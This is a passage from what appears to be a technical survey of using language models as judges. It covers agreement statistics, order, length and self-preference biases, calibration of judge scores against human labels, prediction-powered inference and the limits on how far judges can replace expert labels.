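They agree on 86 answers, which sounds good. But the judge caught only two of the ten bad answers, and most of the agreement comes from both of them passing nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the Brennan-Prediger kappa, but with a different estimate of chance agreement:

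κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the person and the judge would agree if each kept the same pass rate but chose which answers to pass at random. Both would pass an answer 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8 percent of the time and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8 percent of the time, a total of 83.6 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.15, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each had passed half the answers, the same 86 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

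Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad answers, so a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity on two benchmarks can have a different kappa on each. Publishing the full table of the judge's verdicts against the reference labels is safest, and the table also shows what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

### Where the claim of human-level agreement comes from

The claim that judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other comes from a test on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing the answers. The table shows how often GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with those of a randomly chosen person on the first part of each question, and how often two people agreed.

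| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

GPT-4 did about as well as a person by either measure, but the widely quoted 85 percent agreement excludes ties, which leaves out 36 percent of the comparisons. Zheng and colleagues counted a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places, so excluding ties also removes the cases where order bias was visible.

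The agreement rate also depends on the gap in quality between the models being compared. It was about 70 percent for closely matched models and nearly 100 percent when one model was much better. The average therefore overstates agreement on close comparisons, which are the ones evaluators most often need a judge for.

Newer judges have not improved much on this test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges, including several released in early 2026, on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. With ties excluded, the judges agreed with human labels on MT-Bench between 79 and 85 percent of the time. Their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.451 and the much newer GPT-5.4 had 0.457. Even an excellent judge can't score very high, because people agree with each other on only about two thirds of the comparisons.

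Ties probably account for most of the gap between agreement and kappa, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement. They excluded ties from the agreement rate but apparently not from kappa. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77, so chance explains only a small part of the gap. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67 percent, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included.

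### Answers with an objectively right verdict

Human preferences are a poor standard when raters can't tell which answer is correct. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore built 350 pairs of answers in which an answer key or code tests determine the right verdict. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge can't use differences in style between models to identify the correct one.

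Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 50.9 percent with a simple prompt and 56.6 percent with one that told it to answer the question itself first. With the second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3 percent, and o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 80.9 percent at its highest effort setting.

Whether GPT-4o is barely better than random guessing, as Tan and colleagues describe it, depends on how a judge guesses. A judge that tossed a coin for each order of the two answers would pick different answers half the time and score only 25 percent. A judge would score 50 percent if it chose consistently but for irrelevant reasons. Reward models score each answer separately, so the order never changes their choice, which gives them an advantage in Tan and colleagues' comparison with judges.

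The best judges of 2026 do far better. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96.4 percent of JudgeBench pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6 percent and GPT-4o on 66.7 percent. These figures may be slightly too high, because Gemini's kappa of 0.84 would correspond to about 92 percent accuracy on a balanced two-way test. Newer models may also have seen some of the pairs in training, because the pairs have been public since 2024. But Norman and colleagues switched off extended reasoning where they could, which probably lowered the scores of models such as GPT-5.4 (81.2 percent).

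A judge's performance can differ greatly between predicting human preferences and identifying correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but ranked 20th on JudgeBench. A judge that is adequate for choosing the more pleasant reply may therefore be bad at checking mathematics.

A better model is not always a better judge. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions and also judge pairs of answers to them. For three of the four, the overall scores for solving and judging were within about two points of each other. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88 percent of the coding questions and judged only 64 percent of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o was much better at judging mathematics than at solving it. *RankJudge* (2026), which ranks 21 judges on multi-turn conversations, places Claude Opus 4.7 below the smaller Claude Sonnet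 4.6.

Newer tests extend the method to agents. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on whether an agent has used its tools correctly, and allows partial credit as a verdict. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to judge software fixes from SWE-bench. The judge reads the issue and the proposed fix, then predicts whether the fix resolves the issue.

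The wording of the prompt can change the kind of errors a judge makes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares a base prompt with a short and a long variant. On one subset of items, current judges were right 93 to 98 percent of the time. With the base prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra made 31 errors, and the published percentages imply that 22 were too lenient and nine too strict. With the long prompt, it still made 22 lenient errors, but the strict ones rose to 56. DeepSeek V4 Pro's strict errors rose from four to 54, while Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy hardly changed. A prompt that works for one judge therefore needs to be tested again before it is used with another.

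### Order, length and style

To measure order bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of similar quality. They showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65 percent of pairs, compared with 46 percent for GPT-3.5 and 24 percent for Claude-v1. In 75 percent of cases, Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard, because order is more likely to sway a judge when the answers are similar in quality.

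Order bias persists in some recent judges. Norman and colleagues presented each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the share of verdicts for one position departed from 50 percent. The table compares this departure with accuracy on JudgeBench.

| Judge | Departure from 50%, in points | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 95.6% |
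| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 64.5% |

This measure can miss a judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others, because the two tendencies cancel out. Norman and colleagues also counted how often a verdict changed when the two answers were swapped. Across 16 judges, the median rate was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on the harder JudgeBench pairs. Repeating the test with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992, because it made the same order-dependent choices each time.

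To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9 percent of the time.

It is less clear whether this bias has disappeared. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 judges, and suggest the bias is now a much smaller concern. But *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that on MT-Bench, length correlates strongly with win rate for both human raters and the judge. A judge that usually agrees with those raters should show some correlation too, so the near-zero correlations may reflect a problem with the measure.

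A correlation between an answer's length and a judge's score doesn't prove bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. A more direct test is to change the length while keeping the meaning. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) does this for judges that handle images as well as text and finds them more vulnerable to length than to order, so length bias still affects at least some recent judges.

The effect of style is harder to isolate, because rewriting an answer can also change its clarity, but an experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that it may be large. They trained a version of LLaMA-7B on only about 3,000 selected conversations, which raised GPT-4's average score for its answers from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. A version trained on about 77 times as much text scored 6.00. GPT-4 rated the two versions almost equally, although the first scored 37.3 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of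 knowledge, and the second scored 47.1 percent. Some of the gain from the 3,000 conversations was surely real, since a model that follows instructions is more useful, but the result shows how quickly a model can learn a style that a judge rewards.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. It also gives rough sizes for several biases, such as 5 to 15 percent for order and 10 to 20 percent for length. These ranges are of little use for estimating a particular judge's bias, because the effect depends on the model, the prompt and how close the answers are in quality.

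### When a judge grades its own answers

A judge may favour its own answers because they are its own or because they are better. Zheng and colleagues compared models' win rates under each judge with their win rates among human raters. GPT-4's win rate was 10 percent higher when it judged itself than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25 percent higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so they did not conclude that judges prefer their own answers.

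Later studies use an outside estimate of quality. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) treats the verdicts of judges from other model families as the truth. It counts a judge's preference for its own answer as legitimate if those other judges agree, and as illegitimate if they prefer the other answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference score from the score a judge gives its own answer. A judge that scores all answers too high would also show a positive difference, so researchers need to check its scores for other models' answers too.

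A judge may choose its own wrong answer to a difficult question because it can't see the mistake, not because it favours itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses an equally wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If the rates are 40 and 35 percent, for example, only the five-point difference is evidence of self-preference, and the other 35 points reflect the difficulty of the questions.

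In JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3 percent of answer pairs correctly when GPT-4o had written them, but only 44.8 percent when it had written them itself. Favouring its own work can't explain the drop, because it had written both answers in each of those pairs. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on the Claude pairs, so they were somewhat harder in general, but Claude's larger drop suggests that a model has particular trouble spotting its own errors.

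A judge's scores may depend more on who it believes wrote an answer than on the answer itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections on a task that had no correct answer and removed most clues from writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared. Among selections matched for quality, labelling one as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. Hiding authorship should therefore reduce this bias, but a judge may still recognise its own style in a long answer.

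Results from other settings vary. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, finds no sign that GPT-5.4 favoured its own family. GPT-5.5 scored 52.6 percent with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 51.2 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.2 percent with GLM-5. By contrast, Dussert cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which judges favoured job applications written by their own model family, with a bias of 67 to 82 percent. Self-preference therefore seems real for some judges and tasks, but a high average score for a judge's own answers is poor evidence of it.

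### What swapping, references and pooling achieve

The most common remedy for order bias, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times, and otherwise record a tie. This takes two judgments per pair. Assigning the order at random takes only one and balances out the bias over many comparisons, but individual verdicts can still be wrong, which matters if a product uses the judge to choose which answer to show a user. Some prompts, such as the one in *TrustJudge* (2025), also tell the judge to ignore order and length, but evaluators still have to swap the answers to find out whether it ignores order.

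Swapping the order of two answers does not help when the judge prefers the wrong one in both orders. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to mathematics problems that it could solve, because the answers it was judging had misled it. It judged ten problems in both orders and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. Telling it to work out the answer before grading reduced this to six, but it often copied the mistake into its own working. Having it solve the problem separately first, then giving it that solution as a reference, reduced the failures to three. This works only if the reference is right, so an independently checked answer is more valuable for harder problems.

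As with ensembles of reward models, pooling several judges helps only if their errors differ. Dussert summarises a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models from different families correlated better with human judgements than one large judge, at a seventh of the cost. But a panel can be worse than its best member. In *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 97.1 percent of 277 responses, GLM-5 on 94.2 percent and Haiku 4.5 on 87.7 percent, while a majority vote of the three agreed on only 94.6 percent. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have reached about 98.8 percent, so the judges must often have been wrong about the same responses.

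### When competent people disagree

All these tests assume that each item has one correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study what happens when a rating task violates this assumption, and call such tasks indeterminate. For instance, whether a comment is toxic may depend on the cultural context, and a careful rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable.

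Most validation studies make raters choose one option and then take the majority vote as the correct label, which discards information. Suppose 60 percent of raters call a comment toxic. They may firmly believe it is, while the other 40 percent firmly believe it isn't. Or every rater may find both answers reasonable and, when forced to choose, pick "toxic" 60 percent of the time. The votes are identical, but in the second case no rater would object to either verdict. Guerdan and colleagues separate both possibilities from a third source of variation, raters' mistakes.

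Scoring judges against a single label per item can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clear and 40 could reasonably be called either toxic or harmless. When forced to choose, most raters call the 40 unclear comments harmless, so "harmless" becomes their correct label. Judge A also calls them harmless but gets ten of the clear comments wrong. Judge B gets every clear comment right but calls all the unclear ones toxic. Judge A agrees with the labels on 90 comments and judge B on only 60, yet raters would accept all 100 of judge B's verdicts and only 90 of judge A's.

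Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every option they consider reasonable. A simpler alternative is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by their method. According to a summary of the revised paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the improvement was up to 31 percent. Daily.dev reports that the later experiments cover nine commercial models and eleven rating tasks.

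A content filter must either block or allow each comment, even when the right label is unclear. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off as a policy choice. A company might block a comment if half of raters would accept the label "toxic", or only if nearly all would. The best judge may depend on the policy, so developers should choose the policy first.

### Cost, scale and the case for more documentation

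Judges are popular mainly because they are cheap and fast. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 people for about 3,000 votes, while Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts in five weeks. According to *RankJudge*, the open model Gemma 4 31B costs $0.0023 per comparison, or $23 for 10,000. Few organisations could pay experts to check every version of a model on that scale. Human labels also have faults, as Wen and colleagues showed in their experiment with misled evaluators.

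Judges can also apply the same standard repeatedly, depending on how developers run them. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, but as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. A company can update or withdraw a hosted judge without notice. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after completing 87.5 percent of the SWE-bench cases, and the researchers based their main analysis on the other three judges.

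In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), Chehbouni and colleagues question whether these advantages justify evaluators' trust in judges. They examine four common assumptions behind the use of judges and argue that researchers must assess validity and reliability for each particular use. In later guidelines, they object that evaluators often treat a judge as validated because an earlier study used it successfully, even if that study concerned a different task. Llama 3.3 70B's fall from fifth to 20th place between two benchmarks supports this objection.

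As a remedy, Chehbouni and colleagues propose LLJ Cards, a set of 45 questions on five cards covering the context, the evaluation criteria, the prototype, the final judge and its evaluation. The questions include whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all, whose values the criteria reflect, which prompts the developers tried and rejected, and how often they will need to retest the judge. Before using a judge at scale, they suggest, developers should run a small pilot on a random sample and a set of deliberately hard cases, and revise the criteria if necessary. They also suggest defining what the judge must not do, since unacceptable behaviour is often easier to describe than ideal behaviour.

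These questions would expose many of the problems that the bias tests found, and a pilot takes little work compared with a large evaluation. The cards may still encourage box-ticking, because a developer can report a high correlation with human labels without asking whether the labels were right. Chehbouni and colleagues developed the cards around summarisation, safety training and data labelling, and have not tested whether developers who fill them in produce more valid scores. They accept that judges could make longer and more realistic evaluations possible, but they object to using a judge without checking it for the task at hand. The results from current models support that objection, even where average accuracy is high.

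## Calibration of judge scores against human labels

A developer who has human labels for a task can use them to correct a judge's scores as well as to check them. The right correction depends on how the developer uses the scores, because a judge can be accurate for one use and inaccurate for others. A filter that blocks risky replies relies on the judge's stated probabilities, a safety report relies on the average pass rate, and a choice between two models relies only on which one scores higher.

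### Checking stated confidence

To check whether a judge's stated probabilities match its hit rate, researchers group answers by stated probability and count how many in each group people consider good. The table shows invented results for 100 answers.

| Stated probability that the answer is good | Answers | Good according to people | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
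| 0.6 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A calibration curve plots the observed shares against the stated probabilities. For a perfectly calibrated judge, it is a straight diagonal line. Here it is flatter than the diagonal, because the stated probabilities are too extreme at both ends. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group:

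0.50 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.10

The judge's stated probabilities average 0.65, and people consider 65 of the 100 answers good, so the average is right. Its probabilities are still off by ten points on average, but the errors at the two ends cancel out. If the developer counts every answer above 0.5 as a pass, however, the pass rate is 75 percent, which is ten points too high.

Small samples inflate the measured calibration error. If a judge correctly assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of 25 answers, the observed share of positive labels will still differ from 0.6 by about eight percentage points on average due to chance, so even a perfectly calibrated judge would look miscalibrated.

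Isotonic regression can correct a judge's scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses it to convert them into expected labels. The method replaces each score with the average label of the answers that received it, merging neighbouring scores where necessary so that a higher score never gets a lower value. Suppose scores of 5, 6 and 7 have average labels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, with equally many answers at each score. The method merges the last two and assigns 0.45 to both, which leaves the overall average unchanged. Landesberg and Narayan also let the conversion depend on response length, in case the judge overrates long answers.

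### Correcting a pass rate

Many judges give only a pass or a fail. Such a judge passes a share of the good answers equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly passes a share of the bad ones equal to 1 − specificity. The pass rate that a developer observes is therefore

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

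Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model-based judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 60 percent of a system's answers. The true rate is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 46 percent. The observed rate is too high because the system gives many bad answers and the judge passes 30 percent of them. Above a true rate of about 86 percent, the observed rate is too low, because the good answers that the judge wrongly fails outnumber the bad ones it wrongly passes.

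Statisticians call the denominator of the correction Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by about 1.5 when J is 0.65 and by 10 when J is 0.1.

Suppose a second system is also right 46 percent of the time, but its bad answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.50. The judge passes 71 percent of this system's answers. If the developer applies the correction from the first system, that figure drops to 63 percent. Although the two systems are equally accurate, the second leads by 11 points on raw scores and by 17 points after correction.

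A correction fitted on one system may fail on another, even with the same judge, prompt and questions. Training against the judge could easily produce a system on which the correction fails.

### Intervals for a corrected rate

If the 60 percent pass rate comes from 10,000 answers, the ordinary 95 percent confidence interval runs from 59 to 61 percent, far from the true 46 percent. More verdicts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Lee and colleagues' interval also includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which the developer has to estimate from labelled answers. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate t is

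[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed pass rate over n answers. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ bad answers, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ good ones. With 10,000 verdicts and 200 labelled answers (108 bad and 92 good), the interval is 46 percent plus or minus 8 points. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from estimating q₀ and q₁ from the labelled answers.

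Lee and colleagues tested the interval by its coverage, the share of repeated trials in which it contains the true value. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, and ran 10,000 trials at each of 21 true pass rates. Coverage stayed close to 95 percent at all 21 rates. At all but a few of them, the interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value.

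They also used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to estimate six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena. In each of 100 trials, they estimated the judge's error rates from a random tenth of the human-labelled comparisons and tested the result on the rest. Coverage was between 95 and 99 percent, but the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate closely matched models. Because the split was random, the judge's error rates differed between the two parts only by chance. The test therefore supports the interval formula but doesn't show that a correction carries over to a new system.

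### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine predictions with a few trusted labels in a different way. Applied to a judge, the method takes the average score on N unlabelled answers and subtracts the judge's average error on n labelled ones:

estimate = average judge score − average of (judge score − human label)

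The 95 percent interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (judge score − human label) / n + variance of judge scores / N)

In the example, the judge passes 60 percent of the unlabelled answers. On the labelled answers, its pass rate is 14 percentage points higher than the human pass rate, so the estimate is again 46 percent. When N is large, the width of the confidence interval depends mainly on how much the judge's error varies from answer to answer. If the judge's scores were always 0.1 too high, the error would neither bias the estimate nor widen the interval, because the subtraction would remove it.

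The basic method can give a less precise estimate than human labels alone if the judge is poor. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its scores are less informative. The table compares five methods on the example's 10,000 verdicts and 200 randomly chosen labelled answers.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge pass rate | 60% | ± 1.0 points |
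| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 46% | ± 8.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 46% | ± 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 46% | ± 5.7 points |
| PPI++ | 46% | ± 5.2 points |

Here the sensitivity-specificity correction is less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the 200 labels. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence of the system's pass rate. Lee and colleagues examined seven real judges on Chatbot Arena and found that none was accurate enough to make the correction more precise than human labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Under their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least about 85 percent, even when the system is right half the time. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

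The advantage of the sensitivity-specificity correction is that a developer can reuse it when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the labels came from an easier set of questions, on which 75 percent of the answers were good. The judge's average error there would be only about 4 points, so the pass rate that prediction-powered inference gives for the harder questions would rise from 46 percent to 56, while the sensitivity-specificity correction would still give 46.

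*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions make the estimate less precise but not invalid, provided the predictions don't depend on the labelled data. A developer who tunes the judge's prompt on the same 200 labels breaks this condition. The judge's errors will be smaller on those answers than on others, so the correction will be too small.

### Sharing one correction between two systems

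Reusing the judge's error rates requires fewer human labels, but it assumes they are the same for every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests this assumption by comparing the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95 percent intervals in brackets.

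| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Shared sensitivity-specificity correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate correction for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that ruled out any lead for Gemma. Separate corrections did not wrongly rule out a lead, but their interval was too wide to be useful, even with twice as many labels. The pattern was the same with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B.

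In biology, the judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so measuring J for each model would have warned a developer. In maths, the warning was much weaker. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference just included zero. The shared correction still reported a clear lead for Qwen, although the models were almost equal. An interval that includes zero does not show that the error rates are the same, and this one also included a difference of 0.25.

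In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated its lead, and the interval did not contain the true difference. When J is close to zero, the method relies almost entirely on the labelled answers, so an unrepresentative sample of labelled questions might explain the error.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems. This means labelling some answers from every system, which adds back some of the labelling work that a shared correction would save. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs. That may help if a judge is less accurate on one recognisable kind of answer, though each group would still need enough labels.

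Landesberg and Narayan propose the simpler check of labeling 50 to 200 answers from each new system and testing whether the calibrated scores are right on average. They compared five systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Three used Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with a different random seed and another with a different prompt. The fourth used Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth was set up to give unhelpful answers. They used GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and treated GPT-5's scores as the ground truth.

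The calibration fitted on the standard Llama 3.3 system also worked for the other Llama systems, but it overrated the unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, an error the check detected. Over 50 repetitions, 95 percent intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95 percent of the time. But these coverage figures exclude the unhelpful system, the only one for which the calibration failed.

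### Right average, wrong order

Like a benchmark, a judge can rank systems correctly even if its averages are wrong. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the raw scores ordered 91 percent of system pairs correctly, although their intervals had zero coverage. Calibration that accounted for length raised this to 94 percent. The experiment was easier than most real comparisons, because four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful system. If the judge always got those four right, it ordered about 85 percent of the other pairs correctly before calibration and 91 percent after.

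*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can reverse the ranking of systems when its error differs between them. Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and its answers then serve as the answer key. System A gets the same 70 right and 10 more, while System B gets those 70 right and 20 more. A agrees with the judge on the 70 questions both got right and the 20 both got wrong, so it scores 90. B is more accurate but scores only 80, because it shares only 10 of the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking is always completely reversed on two-option questions if every system gets right all the questions the judge does, plus some others.

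The overlap between real models is less regular. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for the ten leading models on MMLU in July 2024. Although Llama's accuracy was 79 percent, the order of the models changed substantially, but it did not fully reverse.

A judge can agree closely with human labels and still make such errors. If it agrees with the truth on 85 percent of answers, its pass rate can be up to 15 points too high for one system and 15 points too low for another. Without further assumptions, it can be trusted to rank two systems correctly only if their pass rates differ by more than 30 points. To rank systems two points apart, it would need agreement above 99 percent. Judges usually do better than this worst case, but an agreement rate alone does not show how much better.

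### How many labels a judge can save

Correcting judge scores with human labels for each system removes the bias, but the labels are expensive. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a judge can reduce the number needed. If the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, 1,000 human labels combined with unlimited judge verdicts and the best possible correction give an estimate no more precise than 2,000 human labels would give alone.

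The proof first shows that no unbiased method is more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. With that method, each label is worth up to 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. It then shows that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system being evaluated, so each label is worth at most two.

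For example, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes ten mistakes. In the best case, the judge fails all ten bad answers but also ten good ones. Half of its fail verdicts are then wrong, and each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. If the judge instead passes every answer, it still agrees with the human labels 90 percent of the time, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

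The theorem assumes pass-or-fail verdicts and a random sample of labelled answers. It also treats the judge as a black box and doesn't use the content of the questions to predict where the judge will err. Most importantly, it compares the judge's accuracy at grading with the system's accuracy at the task. When grading is much easier than the task, a judge can further reduce the number of human labels needed. An extension of the theorem shows that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system can reduce that number by up to a factor of four.

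In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor was often well below two. With pass-or-fail scores, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The factor rose when the scores used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer instead of a simple match. It then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

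Judges have improved a great deal since 2024, but so have the systems they grade, and the bound depends on the difference in ability between them. A judge can still be worth using, because doubling the value of expert labels may save a lot of money, but it cannot replace most of the experts when a developer needs an accurate score for a new frontier model.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Suppose that hurried raters pass every good answer and 30 percent of the bad ones. They would pass 62 percent of the answers from the system whose true rate is 46 percent, and both kinds of correction would converge on 62 percent as the number of labels grew. A perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of only 74 percent, because it would fail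 bad answers that the raters had passed. The correction would then change its accurate pass rate of 46 percent to 62 percent.

The labels may also measure something other than what the developer intended. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni et al.) points out that studies often give raters vague instructions and inconsistent definitions, so raters interpret the task differently. It gives the example of product reviews, where researchers treat star ratings as ground truth even though one review may mix praise and complaints. It also cites a study of posts from marginalised communities, in which people familiar with gang-related activity labelled the posts very differently from people unfamiliar with it.

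Some of the labels used for calibration come from models instead of people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of 54 code samples, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model. Landesberg and Narayan's coverage figures have a similar limitation, because they show how closely calibrated scores from GPT-4.1 nano match GPT-5's labels, not human ones.

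Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any cheap, imperfect grader, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. A developer could therefore treat ordinary raters as the judge and correct their ratings with a smaller number of expert labels. This would help with code or medical advice, where experts can find errors that others miss, but less with toxicity, where there may be no single correct label.

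## Trials and field studies of transfer to real use

Researchers can measure directly whether a model that fixes benchmark bugs saves programmers time, or whether one that passes medical exams helps patients.

Some studies test transfer to real use with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI or for which tasks. Others ask the people who would make the decision in real life, such as the maintainers of a software project, to judge a model's work. Field studies use records of ordinary work before and after people adopted AI. They cover far more people than a trial can, but the comparison is less reliable because those people chose when to adopt it.

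A high benchmark score may fail to carry over to real use because real tasks differ from the benchmark's, or because the benchmark measures only part of what matters. People may also not get the best work out of the model, or another stage of the task may limit the result. A better model would help more with some of these problems than with others.

### Programmers who know their code well

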